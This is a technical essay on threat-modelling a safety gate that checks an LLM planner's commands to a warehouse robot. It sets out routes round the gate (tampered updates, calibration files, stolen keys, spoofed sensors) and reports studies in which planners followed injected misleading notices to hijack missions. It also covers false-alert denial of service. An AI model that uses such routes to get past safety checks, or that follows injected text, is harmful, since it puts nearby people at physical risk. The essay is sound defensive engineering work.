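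In SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes Industrial Robot Fleets to Hacking*, Vera Mens of the security company Claroty, who found the flaw, describes the arm's control box as a general-purpose Linux computer. She says the networks around these arms are often undivided, so an intruder who gets into one machine may be able to reach the rest.

A gate that ran as an ordinary program on the same computer would not have been a reliable defence in either case, because an intruder with full control of the computer could stop it, loosen its limits or use its key to approve commands. A gate on a separate processor would have kept checking, as long as the motors accepted commands only from it. Universal Robots' advisory doesn't say whether the arm's built-in safety functions keep working after such an attack, so a buyer should ask.

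Severity scores are a poor guide to physical danger here. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), the entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the Unitree flaw 7.3, well below the score for the arm, but both scores rate the loss of control over a computer, not how badly the robot could injure a bystander.

Universal Robots fixed the flaw in version 5.25.1. Owners who can't update immediately can disable the service or restrict it to trusted computers. NVD's *CVE-2026-8153 Detail* (2026), as published on 8 May, listed only versions before 5.21.1 as vulnerable, so an owner who relied on it and installed 5.21.1 would have remained exposed.

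In the warehouse, the service socket should move from the motor bus to the gate's input side, so that the gate checks commands from a laptop plugged into it just as it checks those from any other sender.

### Maintenance and override modes

An engineer replacing the laser scanner has to move the robot while the gate has no distances to check, and a fail-closed gate blocks the commands. A switch that turns the gate off would let the engineer work, but sooner or later somebody will forget to turn it back on, and commands will keep reaching the motors unchecked.

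Keeping the gate running with a different envelope would be safer. For example, the robot might move at up to 0.1 m/s, one joint at a time, only while the engineer holds down a button on the robot, for ten minutes at most (invented figures). The motor controllers would never accept unapproved commands, so the maintenance switch could be removed.

Software can have overrides too. In Strands Labs' kit, a developer can turn off network authentication with a single preset meant for local work, or more explicitly with two settings, so that nobody disables it by changing one variable. Either way, the software logs an error whenever a session opens. For physical commands, the kit asks a person for approval through a channel that the language model can't write to, so a misled model can't approve its own command. A maintenance mode also needs a control channel that the planner can't write to.

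Emergencies are harder to handle. If the arm has pinned a packer against a shelf, the distance check may block the movement that would free them. People can instead use a manual brake release, which lets them push the arm away by hand without giving any program a way around the gate.

### Unsigned updates

An attacker who can replace the motor controller's software doesn't need to send it any forbidden commands. The gate would continue to sign and log approvals, but the new software would ignore them.

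Two of the robots in Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' study had this weakness. The window cleaner accepted new software from anyone who connected to it. The exoskeleton's updates carried only a checksum, a short number that can reveal accidental errors but that anyone can recalculate after changing the file.

The countermeasure is to sign updates and have each device verify the signature before installing them. The device should also refuse versions older than its current one, since an old version with a known flaw still has a valid signature. *Governable AI* (2025) proposes that a trusted computing platform also verify the signature of the enforcement program when it loads, and that the program verify the signature of each rule it loads. These checks would catch a file altered after installation. No signature check helps if an attacker has the manufacturer's signing key.

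### The gate's own settings and keys

Requiring two people to sign changes to the speed limits, as suggested earlier, protects the obvious settings, but calibration files are easier to overlook. Strands Labs points out that these files determine how a joint command becomes a physical movement, so a swapped file can cause unexpected motion.

Suppose someone enters half the true wheel radius in the warehouse robot's calibration. The gate approves 0.3 m/s, but the motor controller turns the wheels twice as fast as it should, so the robot drives at 0.6 m/s. The wheel sensors don't reveal the error because the software converts their readings with the same wrong radius and reports 0.3 m/s. The laser scanner would reveal it by measuring the shelves approaching at 0.6 m/s. Calibration files therefore need the same signatures as the limits.

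Anyone who can use the gate's signing key can approve any command. A security chip can hold the key and sign commands without releasing it, so an intruder can't copy the key and use it elsewhere. But an intruder who controls the gate's processor can still use the chip to sign commands.

The power to replace keys needs as much protection as the keys themselves. Wu and colleagues analysed a protocol from their own company in which an action normally requires contributions from five separately controlled parts of the system. When certificate replacement was available, three were enough. The warehouse could have a similar gap. If one administrator can register new signing keys, that person can create both of the signatures that a new speed limit requires. Registering a key should therefore take two people as well. (Replacing keys after a compromise is a matter for the runbooks.)

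### Access control on messages: SROS2

SROS2 is a set of tools for managing the security functions of DDS, the messaging layer beneath ROS 2. According to *Robot Operating System 2* (2022), these functions authenticate participants with digital signatures, apply an access control policy to each one, and encrypt messages so that outsiders can't read or replay them. In the warehouse robot, the policy could allow only the gate to publish on the topic that carries approved drive commands. *RIPA* (2026), a study of attacks on simulated robots, confirms that SROS2's authentication and encryption prevent unauthorised publication.

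*SROS* (2016), about a predecessor for the original ROS, calls it daunting to write a policy by hand that defines every legitimate exchange, and offers to generate one from logged traffic. If the joystick program were running during the logging, the generated policy would allow it. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) warns that security adds time to each message, which matters for control topics that run at 100 to 1,000 messages a second. The same survey cites three design flaws, found in 2022, that let participants keep access without authorisation.

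The larger problem is that SROS2 depends on the security of the computer it runs on. DiLuoffo, Michalson and Sunar (2019), in *Credential Masquerading and OpenSSL Spy*, note that DDS security assumes a secure operating system and does no ongoing integrity checks. Liu and colleagues add that key stores and configuration files can remain open to attack even when the security features are on. An intruder with root access, as in the Unitree case, could use the credentials of any program on that computer.

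SROS2 also protects only ROS 2 messages, not the commands sent over the motor bus. Many robots, like cars, use a type of cable network called a CAN bus. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026) cites work in which attackers with access to a car's unprotected CAN bus could override the driver's commands.

### A motor controller that checks approvals

The motor controller can reject any command that lacks the gate's signed approval for that exact speed. *LAP* (2026), a protocol for AI agents that operate laboratory instruments, applies a similar rule to hazardous operations, and the instrument also accepts each approval only once.

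Heydari Shahna and colleagues tested how much the final check needs to cover. One version of their excavator gate verified only that an approval was genuine, unexpired and unused. It let through 120 unauthorised commands in 552 simulated attacks, including cases where someone had withdrawn permission or substituted a different target after the approval. The full version also checked the command, the current permissions and the machine's position, and let through none. It accepted all 120 harmless commands too, whereas a version that required exactly the same position as at approval refused 24 of them because the position had drifted by 4 mm.

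The warehouse's motor controllers are too simple to look up permissions, but they can compare a command with its approval. Each approval lasts only 0.1 s, so withdrawing a permission soon takes effect.

Even verifying a signature may be too much for a small controller. Signatures are also long for the older type of CAN bus, where a message carries at most eight bytes of data and a signature in the common Ed25519 scheme takes 64. A message authentication code, a short value calculated with a secret key that the gate and the controller share, fits more easily. But anyone who has the controller's key can then create approvals as well as check them. Each controller should have its own key, so that a thief who extracts one can't command the others.

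### A separate device on the motor bus

The remaining option is a small computer between the robot's computer and the motors, with a separate connector for each, that forwards only permitted commands. It works with ordinary motor controllers, and an intruder on the robot's computer can't bypass it unless a second cable links that computer to the motors. The warehouse robot's gate processor can do this.

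Some processors offer part of this protection on a single chip. *HECTOR-V* (2020) describes a research design in which a hardware monitor decides which component may use a peripheral, such as a motor interface, and can reserve it for one component at a time. *You Can't Always Check What You Wanted* (2023) describes a design that checks actuator commands in a hardware-protected part of the processor. Its test cases include a quadcopter and a robotic arm. A gate built like this could keep working even if an intruder had root access to the ordinary operating system, as long as that system had no other way to reach the motors. But the 2023 design checks commands selectively, so it doesn't meet Anderson's requirement that the check run on every access.

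| Countermeasure | Unchecked commands it blocks | What it still depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SROS2 | ROS 2 messages from programs without permission | The operating system, the key store and a correct policy |
| Approval checked at the motor controller | Anything on the bus without a valid approval | The gate's key, the controller's software and the absence of an override |
| Separate device on the motor bus | Anything sent from the robot's computer | The wiring, the device's own software and its settings |

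The warehouse robot's wiring should be changed first. Making the gate processor the only link between the robot's computer and the motor bus, and putting the modem and service socket on its input side, closes three of the five open routes. Closing the other two, the maintenance switch and the update program, requires changes to the motor controllers. If the owner is replacing the controllers' software anyway, it makes sense to add the approval check at the same time. The check would also stop commands from a device attached directly to the bus. The threat model should exclude an attacker who can open the robot and replace a motor controller. SROS2 is still worth enabling on the robot's computer, where it keeps stray programs from sending commands to the gate.

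## How could the gate approve a harmful command?

A gate that checks every command and has not been tampered with can still approve a harmful one. Its information about the warehouse may be false, or the warehouse may change after the check. Commands that are harmless individually may cause harm together. A command may also be physically safe but serve a purpose that nobody authorised.

### False information about the surroundings

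Suppose the packer is two metres ahead but the laser scanner reports four. The control barrier function described earlier limits the speed to 1.75 m/s at four metres, so the gate approves a command for 1.0 m/s. At the true distance, the gate would have reduced the speed to 0.75 m/s.

*Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* gives a hypothetical example with a more sophisticated checker, which predicts the next few seconds before it approves a movement. A sticker near a glass door distorts what the robot's camera detects, so the checker predicts no obstacle for the next three seconds and approves a movement into the door.

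The gate can also approve a harmful command without an attacker if it uses the same camera as the planner. When the camera misses a person, the planner proposes to drive forward and the gate approves the command because neither has detected the person. Suppose a camera and a laser scanner each miss somebody once in 1,000 encounters (an invented figure). If their errors are independent, both miss the same person once in a million encounters. If the gate relies on the planner's camera, the rate is still one in 1,000. The warehouse gate has its own scanner, although thick dust in the aisle could affect both sensors at once.

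An attacker can replay a sensor's earlier genuine readings, so checking each sensor for unusual readings isn't enough. *Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) describes a countermeasure for drones that doesn't rely on any particular sensor. It assumes that an attacker controls at most *s* of the *p* sensors and that the errors of the others stay within a known bound. The filter takes each possible group of *p* − *s* sensors and calculates which positions and speeds would explain the group's recent readings, given the drone's recent commands. If none would, at least one sensor in the group must be giving false readings, and the filter drops the group. It treats all the positions and speeds calculated from the remaining groups as possible, and changes the original command only as much as needed to make it safe for all of them.

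Suppose the gate in the warehouse has two scanners, at most one of which gives a false reading. One reports the packer at 4 metres and the other at 1.2 metres. Either could be right, so the gate has to assume 1.2 metres and limit the speed to 0.5 × (1.2 − 0.5) = 0.35 m/s. If a third scanner also reports 4 metres, the gate can identify the false reading and let the robot drive at 1.0 m/s.

Tan and colleagues tested the filter in simulation and on a real drone, and it kept the drone safe during sensor attacks. Their guarantee holds only if the attacker controls no more sensors than the designer assumed and there is a command that is safe in every plausible state. The second condition is hard to verify in advance, so in the tests the drone switched to zero velocity when the filter found no such command. An attacker could use this fallback to stop a robot with one false reading.

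The method is also likely to work less well for people's positions than for a drone's own. A drone's movement follows from its commands, so a false reading soon contradicts the calculated position. A packer can start walking at any moment, so many more readings are plausible.

### Changes between check and motion

A gate's information can be true during the check but false by the time the motors turn. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. *Mind the Gap* (2025) identifies a possible gap of this kind outside robotics, in 56 of 66 test tasks for AI agents that work with software such as email and calendars.

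In 300 ms, a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.48 m, and the warehouse robot covers 0.3 m at 1.0 m/s. If the gate uses a distance that is 300 ms old, the packer may therefore be 0.78 m closer to the robot than the gate calculates, which is more than the envelope's half-metre clearance.

The countermeasure is to timestamp every reading, reject old ones, and subtract the distance that the robot and the packer could have covered since the measurement. Approvals should also expire quickly. In the warehouse, they expire after 0.1 s. These measures don't help when somebody steps out from behind a shelf, because no reading included that person. The robot needs a lower speed limit wherever people can appear suddenly.

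For some changes, the controller can close the gap completely. *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues, 2026) considers an assembly line that an operator can pause. A planner sends a command to restart the conveyor, but the operator pauses the line to clear a jam before the command arrives. In the experiment, a checker between the planner and the line's controller used its own copy of the line's state, which lagged slightly behind the original. In 567 of 1,100 trials with a pause shortly after the command, the controller acted on the command even though the line was paused.

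That rate mostly reflects when the researchers chose to pause the line. The gap was short, and the check missed at least half of the pauses that came 6 to 16 ms after the command. When the controller checked its own state in the same cycle as it acted, it never acted on a paused line in 1,100 trials and still carried out every valid command.

An operator may also pause the line and resume it before the command takes effect. A controller that checks only the present state finds the line running, and it carried out 285 of 1,000 such commands. This could be dangerous if someone who cleared a jam during the pause is still nearby. To prevent this, the controller can keep a counter that increases whenever the line's state changes. Each command includes the counter value that the checker saw, and the controller refuses the command if the counter has changed since. With the counter, the controller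 blocked all 1,000 commands.

The counter must track relevant changes and ignore unrelated ones. When it increased with every change in the controller's data, including unrelated changes, the controller failed to carry out between 37% and 100% of valid commands. When it covered only the line's state, it blocked no valid commands. D'Agati and colleagues used software controllers, so no conveyor moved, and assumed that planners may be faulty but not malicious.

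If a supervisor closes aisle 4 to clean up a spill, the gate's processor should store the closure and count each change to it. But no controller stores the packer's true position, so a counter can't show that the packer has moved, and only safety margins can allow for that movement.

The robot's own approval or configuration may change too. RLSOK, an open-source tool, compares both with an approved record just before a command goes out, according to its developer in the forum thread *Should robot software have execution authorization separate from deployment?* In one test, its verdict changed from "would allow" to "would block" after somebody replaced the active motion controller. The hardware was simulated and the tool sent no commands, so the test shows only that RLSOK can detect such a replacement.

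### Harmless steps that cause harm together

Suppose a shelf can carry 100 kg and the robot stacks 12 kg bins on it. The ninth bin brings the load to 108 kg, and the shelf may collapse. A gate that checks one command at a time would approve all nine placements because each bin is within the arm's limits.

The order of steps can also matter. *SafeMind* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of rule for robot tasks. Some conditions must hold at every step, such as a blade staying still while a hand is inside the machine. Some actions must come before others, such as depressurising a pressure cooker before opening it. Other actions have a deadline, such as turning off a stove within two steps. *SENTINEL* (2025) expresses the first two kinds in temporal logic, the notation RoboGuard uses. It leaves out rules with exact times because current household simulators don't keep time accurately enough to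 test them.

The gate therefore needs to keep a record of what it has already approved. In the warehouse, a short program could add up the weight on each shelf and refuse the ninth bin. It would miss bins that people put there by hand without scanning them. The program also has to keep the total after a delivery ends, or a hostile planner could spread the nine bins over several deliveries.

### PROTEA

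A running total works for the shelf because somebody anticipated that case. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as a judge to try to detect harmful sequences without a rule for each one.

In the paper's example, a household robot is supposed to serve coffee. An attacker has altered the plan so that the robot also puts medicine in a box and later throws the box away. Putting medicine in a box and throwing away an empty box are both harmless, so the harm is apparent only to someone who remembers that the medicine is inside.

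PROTEA first removes every object that the plan doesn't use from its description of the home, to give the judge less to read. It then checks the plan one action at a time. The judge receives the action, the earlier actions and the current state of the relevant objects, and classifies the action as malicious or not. If the action passes, another model call predicts how it would change the surroundings, and PROTEA saves the result for the next step. By the time the robot is about to throw the box away, the saved state should show that the medicine is inside it.

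This takes two model calls for each approved action, so a plan with 20 actions needs about 40. It also means PROTEA's memory contains predictions, not measurements. If the gripper had dropped the medicine on the floor, the saved state would still show it in the box.

Altaweel and colleagues built a dataset of harmless and malicious plans, starting from 750 household plans for a simulator. They wrote 91 harmful behaviours, such as putting paper on a stove and switching the stove on, and inserted them into ordinary plans. In the hardest cases, at least five harmless steps separated the harmful ones.

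PROTEA was compared with the same model reading the whole plan once. Recall is the share of malicious plans that the judge detected, and precision is the share of its alarms that were correct.

| Judge | Recall, single reading | Recall, PROTEA | Precision, single reading | Precision, PROTEA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 92.4% | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 85.6% | 96.3% | 75.4% |
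| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 94.6% | 92.9% | 68.9% |

For these three models, PROTEA detected about as many malicious plans as the single reading did but raised many more false alarms. With Grok, nearly a third of the alarms were false. The judges flagged the robot for merely approaching a bin, and treated throwing away clean towels as malicious when it was only wasteful. In a real home or warehouse, where nearly every plan is harmless, an even larger share of alarms would be false.

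*StepSafe* (2026) describes the same difficulty for AI agents in general. A monitor must check earlier steps to detect risks that build up, but if it flags personal data as soon as it appears, it may block a report the user authorised.

PROTEA helped models that had more trouble with long plans. In a single reading, Llama 3.3-70B detected 78.7% of the malicious plans, Mixtral-8x22B 53.2% and Phi-4 50.7%. Removing irrelevant objects improved recall by up to about 30% on the medium and hard plans, and the full method gave these three models their best results. It also helped most with the loss of important items, the hardest harm for the models to detect.

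The researchers also ran the medicine plan on a real robot arm, which threw the container away. This showed that a robot can carry out such a plan, but it did not show that PROTEA would stop it in time. The method assumes that the judge is trustworthy. All six models are older than those now in use, so the exact percentages matter less than the difference between the two groups.

### Safe motion that nobody authorised

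A command can also be wrong even if it is safe at every step and as part of a sequence. *AuthGuard-R*, a design that Saidattu Chepuri and Vikas Srivastava published in September 2026, addresses what they call safety-compliant mission hijacking. In their example, an operator asks a hospital robot to take medicine to Nurse Station 101. The robot's camera reads a notice that Station 101 is closed and that packages should go to Station 103. The planner changes the destination, and the robot takes the medicine to the wrong station without breaking a speed limit or touching anyone.

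A plan *P* counts as a successful hijacking of mission *M* when

*X*(*P*) · *S*(*P*) · (1 − *A*(*P*, *M*)) = 1

Each term is either 0 or 1. *X* is 1 if the robot can carry out the plan, *S* is 1 if the safety gate accepts every action in it, and *A* is 1 if the mission authorises every action. The product is therefore 1 only for a plan that works, passes the safety gate and includes at least one unauthorised action.

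The hijacking can take other forms. The robot may pick up the wrong container, enter an extra room or switch on a camera that the job doesn't need. It may drive faster than the mission allows but below the general speed limit. An attacker can also present a valid mission to a different robot, or use false warnings to keep a robot waiting.

### The signed mission and the two gates

The defence begins before the robot moves, when a program turns the operator's request into a structured mission. The mission names the robot, lists the permitted actions, objects and regions, and sets numerical limits and conditions. It also includes an expiry time and a one-time number. A language model may help to draft the mission, but if the request is ambiguous, the program must prompt the operator to clarify it. For example, if the request is "Bring the package to the office", the operator must identify the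 package and the office. Once the request is clear, the operator reviews the mission and signs it.

The planner may propose any way of carrying out the mission but can't change the mission itself. A separate program converts each proposal into a fixed format without guessing missing details. The authorisation gate compares the result with the signed mission and the robot's current state, since the robot may have permission to open its compartment at the destination but not on the way. The safety gate then checks whether the action is physically safe. If Station 101 really is closed, the operator must sign a new version of the mission.

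The warehouse robot's signed mission might specify the blue bin, aisle 4 and one packing desk. Authority narrowing would already stop a trip to the loading dock if the dock was outside the permitted area. The mission would also stop the robot from delivering the bin to the wrong desk within that area.

Chepuri and Srivastava prove that an attacker can get an unauthorised action through only by forging a signature or finding two missions with the same hash, a short value calculated from a mission's contents. Both are practically impossible with current methods. The proof assumes that the program comparing actions with the mission is correct.

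### How well did AuthGuard-R work?

In the simplest experiment, the researchers wrote 11 unauthorised but physically safe actions and 7 legitimate ones. A safety gate alone accepted all 11 unauthorised actions, as it should have, because the researchers had chosen them to satisfy its rules. Both gates together blocked all 11 and allowed all 7 legitimate actions.

The larger, 240-trial experiment mentioned earlier tested whether planners would propose such actions. Each of the four series in the table had six kinds of attack, with ten trials of each. In the fixed series, the researchers used prepared misleading text and strengthened it over up to three rounds. In the adaptive series, a second copy of the planner's model rewrote the text after seeing the planner's response.

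| Planner | Attack | Planner followed it | Gate rejected the action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fixed | 11 of 60 | 11 of 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Adaptive | 12 of 60 | 12 of 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fixed | 50 of 60 | 50 of 50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Adaptive | 36 of 60 | 36 of 36 |

Substituting one object for another worked every time against Claude in the fixed series and accounted for ten of the 11 successful attacks. Neither planner ever activated a tool or sensor that the mission didn't permit. Adaptive attacks did worse than fixed ones against Qwen, so 60% isn't an upper limit on what an adaptive attacker could achieve.

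Replacing one of these planners with the other would change the number of unauthorised proposals severalfold, but the gate's rules would stay the same. That is a good reason to keep authorisation out of the planner. However, the experiment didn't include a robot or a simulator, and seven legitimate actions are too few to estimate how often the gate would interrupt normal work.

The gate accepted one action that it should have rejected. The robot was supposed to return to its base only when its battery was low, but the mission left out that condition, so the gate let the robot return. After the researchers added the condition, the gate rejected the same action.

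Such omissions are probably the main weakness of a signed mission. A worker who approves dozens of missions in a shift may stop reading them closely, and the gate will enforce whatever the worker signs. False information about the robot's location can also lead the gate to approve a harmful command. If the robot's software reports Room 101 when the robot is in Room 103, the gate can approve a delivery to the wrong room.

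### Can fixed rules judge context?

AuthGuard-R and the shelf total both depend on rules written in advance. The main objection to such rules is that harm often depends on context the rule writer didn't foresee. *RoboSafe* (2025) reports that attackers can easily bypass the static rules in earlier defences. One of its test tasks is to put a fork in a microwave and turn it on. A designer can forbid metal in microwaves, but can't list every dangerous combination of objects.

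A language model used as judge can recognise the danger of a fork in a microwave without a special rule, but it may make the same mistakes as the planner. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models tend to make the same errors, especially when they are accurate or have the same developer or underlying design. Using the best available model for both jobs could therefore make the judge less independent.

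Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. A standard formula converts *n* judges with an average correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the best single judge did better than the panel because the weaker judges made the same mistakes and outvoted it.

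These studies compared models that judged or answered written material, and none compared a robot's planner with its judge. In Grover's experiment, GPT-6 Astra declined the same instructions that it had attempted as a planner. This suggests that a judge can correct the planner even when both use the same model, if the judge is asked a different question.

Asking the judge a different question from the planner's doesn't help if the evidence is wrong. If the planner's camera shows a blur where a doll is lying, a judge that receives the same image is no more likely to recognise the doll. The judge should therefore have its own view of the scene where possible, and should use a model from another developer.

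Fixed rules can miss hazards that nobody foresaw, but that doesn't justify replacing them. When a judge that reviews plans finds a real hazard, an engineer can often turn it into a rule. In the medicine example, a program could record what the robot puts into each box and stop it from throwing away any box that contains medicine. That rule would need no language model, but somebody would first have to realise that medicine can end up in a box.

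## What does the threat model leave out, and who covers it?

The threat model for the warehouse gate leaves out several things, such as an attacker who opens the robot and replaces a motor controller. Exclusions come in three kinds. A delegated threat is one that another safeguard handles, such as a burglar kept out by a locked door. An assumption is a condition that must hold for the gate to guarantee anything, for example that attackers can't forge signatures. An accepted risk is one that the owner could reduce but doesn't, because the remedy doesn't seem worthwhile.

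An accepted risk is easy to present as an assumption. "Nobody will plug a laptop into the motor bus" is an accepted risk, because the owner could pay to move the service socket and the gate would no longer depend on that assumption. Anyone who writes that sentence should say who agreed to the risk.

### When is an exclusion sound?

A sound exclusion is written down, has an owner, and includes a way to notice if it fails. "Physical security is out of scope" meets only the first condition. A better version would be "The gate doesn't protect against anyone who opens the casing. The site manager is responsible for keeping the casing shut, and staff check its seal at every shift change."

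The sign is usually the hardest part, because it has to come from something that the failure doesn't also disable. An attacker who controls the gate can make it write a perfectly normal log. For the warehouse robot, the usual exclusions might look like this:

| Exclusion | Kind | Owner | Sign of failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Somebody opens the robot | Delegated | Site manager | A broken seal |
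| Attackers can forge signatures | Assumption | Gate's manufacturer | The gate's log contains a command that the sender's log lacks |
| Part of the trusted computing base is compromised | Assumption | Gate's manufacturer | A separate sensor measures movement that the gate didn't approve |
| The emergency stop fails | Delegated | Integrator | The button fails a regular test |
| The model provider's systems are compromised | Delegated | Provider, under its contract | A fixed set of test requests starts to produce different plans |
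| An attacker keeps the robot stopped | Partly accepted | Warehouse manager | Refusals rise above their usual level |

The threat model can exclude opening the casing, but it has to deal with everything people can do from outside, so "physical access" would be too broad for the first row. Packers touch the robot all day and must be able to reach its stop button. Any of them could hang a coat over the laser scanner.

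The row on signatures includes stolen keys as well as forgery. The proofs for *AuthGuard-R* assume that attackers can't forge signatures in practice, and they don't cover stolen keys. Comparing the two logs would expose a thief who sends commands from another machine. The Ed25519 signature scheme may also become insecure while the robot is still in use, since a large quantum computer could break it. The paper names ML-DSA as a standardised alternative, but ML-DSA's shortest signatures take 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for Ed25519. The assumption about forgery is therefore reasonable only if the manufacturer can replace the signature scheme in robots already in use.

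A trusted part can also fail without an attacker. *AuthGuard-R* keeps a registry of completed missions so that nobody can run one twice. If a crash makes the robot restore yesterday's copy of the registry, a mission completed this morning can become valid again, with a genuine signature. A hardware counter that can only increase would reveal that the copy is old.

The warehouse can observe the model provider less than any other owner. Nagaraja and colleagues pointed out that a cloud model may use documents the warehouse has no record of. Daily test requests give some warning, but a model's answers vary from day to day, so staff would have to look for a lasting change in the plans.

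### Denial of service

Most exclusions concern something that breaks, but a denial-of-service attack can succeed while a fail-closed gate works as designed. The gate stops the robot when a check can't be completed, so an attacker who can prevent a check can stop the robot at will.

An attacker can block genuine commands by flooding the gate with forged ones. If the gate needed half a millisecond to verify a signature (an invented figure), two thousand forged commands a second would keep it fully occupied. It would reject every forgery, but genuine commands would wait in the queue until they were more than 200 milliseconds old, and the gate would have to refuse those too. The countermeasure is to limit the number of messages from each source before verifying any signatures. RCAN's *Safety Invariants* requires such a limit for each role and source. Safety messages are exempt from the limit,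 so anyone able to send them can hold the robot still indefinitely. The gate should therefore accept remote stops only from authenticated senders.

False safety alerts can stop a robot just as a flood of messages can. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) studies alerts of one to five tokens that an attacker injects into a robot's audio channel. The model halts the robot because it was trained to heed warnings. Steinberg and Gal argue that any instruction to ignore false alerts also makes the model ignore real ones, and that filtering out words such as "stop" would defeat the purpose of having a microphone. The warehouse robot has no microphone, but its planner could read a false warning on a carton.

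The simplest attack is to stop the robot by standing in front of it. Designers should not try to prevent this, because a robot that kept driving would be far more dangerous than one that anybody can stop.

If the gate let commands through when overloaded, flooding it would be a way to bypass it. *AuthGuard-R* warns against executing the planner's raw command when the authorisation program has crashed.

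False stops also tempt staff to switch the gate off, so an attacker who causes enough of them may end up with an easier target. Partly to remove this temptation, Sentinel, an open-source hardware gate (unrelated to the household benchmark of the same name), normally reduces an excessive command to the limit instead of refusing it. This helps when a command is too fast, but not when the scanner's reading is missing, because the gate then can't determine a safe speed.

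Since the gate can't prevent every forced stop, the designers should make stops less harmful. *AuthGuard-R* suggests authorising a few emergency actions in advance: stopping, releasing a dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and asking a person for help. In the warehouse, the gate should be able to check each of these without a network connection. Returning to a marked position involves driving, so the robot should do it only while the scanner works. If the scanner is covered, the robot can only stop and call for help.

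European law also puts people's safety ahead of the robot's availability. Under the EU Machinery Regulation (consolidated text on EUR-Lex), the loss of a wireless link must not lead to a hazardous situation, and remote-controlled machinery must stop if no validation signal arrives within a specified time. Autonomous mobile machinery that needs a remote supervisory function must not be able to operate while that function is inactive, so jamming the supervisor's link would presumably stop such a machine by design. None of these provisions requires the manufacturer to keep deliveries running during an attack.

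The warehouse's owner must then decide how much lost work to accept. If an attacker could cause ten stops a day and each took three minutes to clear (invented figures), the robot would lose half an hour a day. That may cost less than a second scanner and a backup radio. A hospital robot carrying urgent medicine would justify the extra equipment, or at least a person ready to carry the medicine by hand.

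### Three published scope statements

*AuthGuard-R* has the most precise list. Its trusted parts include the key store, the clock, the state estimator, two gates, the registry, an emergency controller, the mission compiler, which turns a request into a structured mission, and the encoder, which prepares the mission for signing. The paper excludes physical extraction of keys, malicious authorised operators, a compromised gate and attacks on the state estimator's inputs. It also states that the model doesn't prevent flooding, power failure or physical obstruction. It calls for mission review and independent testing to cover some of these gaps, but doesn't say who should do them. That is normal for a research paper, but anyone who deploys the design has to assign this work.

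A single sentence in RCAN places hardware safety systems, such as emergency stops and physical limits, outside the protocol's scope. Its first rule is that no remote command may bypass a robot's emergency-stop state, but it doesn't require robots to have an emergency stop, so a robot with no stop button could apparently still conform.

RCAN is also unclear about when a robot that has lost its network must stop. The rule allows one configured interval, but the recommended heartbeat timeout is twice as long. With an interval of 200 milliseconds, a robot driving at 1.0 m/s would travel either 0.2 or 0.4 metres before it began to stop. The rule and the timeout are compatible if the interval in the rule starts when the robot detects the loss, so an integrator should check which reading the robot's software follows.

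Sentinel's funding page makes the most modest claims of the three. The device sits between the controller and the actuator and enforces limits on quantities such as speed and position. In its demonstration, it keeps one actuator between 10° and 170°. The page describes it as "not a safety-rated device" and adds that no single layer can make a robot safe around people, since safety also depends on the robot's mechanics, load, gripper and workspace. The project has postponed tests of tampering and bypasses, as well as an independent sensor to confirm what the actuator did. It plans to publish logs and failure counts that other laboratories can reproduce, which would give outsiders evidence of some failures.

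*AuthGuard-R* assumes a working emergency controller, RCAN leaves emergency stops to the hardware, and Sentinel has no safety rating. A robot built from all three therefore has no certified emergency stop unless the integrator adds one.

### ISO 10218 and IEC 62443

ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, divides the work between the robot's maker and the integrator, who builds the robot into a working system. Part 1, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), treats the robot as partly completed machinery, while Part 2 covers the finished application. Part 1 deals with misuse "reasonably foreseeable by the manufacturer", and ISO's scope for Part 2 refers to misuse reasonably foreseeable by the integrator. If packers at one site tend to stack cartons in front of the scanner, the robot's maker may not be able to know, but the integrator can find out by visiting.

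The 2025 edition avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only an application, not a robot alone, can be validated as collaborative. Similarly, a gate's maker can show that the gate holds an arm below a certain speed, but whether that speed is safe depends on what the arm is carrying and who is nearby. Part 2 now includes most of the requirements in ISO/TS 15066, the specification for limits on contact force.

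Part 1 now includes cybersecurity, but only "to the extent that it applies to industrial robot safety", so it covers an intruder who raises the speed limit but probably not one who copies the floor plan. The standard is also written for workplaces that are closed to the public and staffed by working adults. Part 1's scope excludes service robots in places the public can enter, so a delivery robot in a hospital corridor would need a different standard.

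IEC 62443, a series of security standards for industrial control systems, divides responsibility in a similar way, with separate requirements for product suppliers, companies that integrate and maintain systems, and plant owners. It also grades protection in four levels according to the attacker's means, from accidental misuse to skilled attackers with extensive resources. The parties can use these levels to state which attackers they exclude. The threat model by Nagaraja and colleagues excludes attackers with the resources of a state, which roughly corresponds to leaving out the highest level.

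### The Machinery Regulation

Unlike these voluntary standards, the EU Machinery Regulation is binding. It replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. Some older guidance gives the uncorrected date of 14 January; the consultancy IBF Solutions lists the correction.

Three requirements in its section on protection against corruption matter most for a gate. Connecting another device to the machine must not lead to a hazardous situation. Safety-critical software and data must be "adequately protected against accidental or intentional corruption". The machine must also collect evidence of any intervention in its software or configuration, whether legitimate or not, which makes a sign of failure compulsory.

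Another section requires control systems to withstand, where appropriate to the risks, "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties". A manufacturer therefore can't escape responsibility for a foreseeable attack, such as one through a service port that visitors can reach, by excluding that attack from the threat model.

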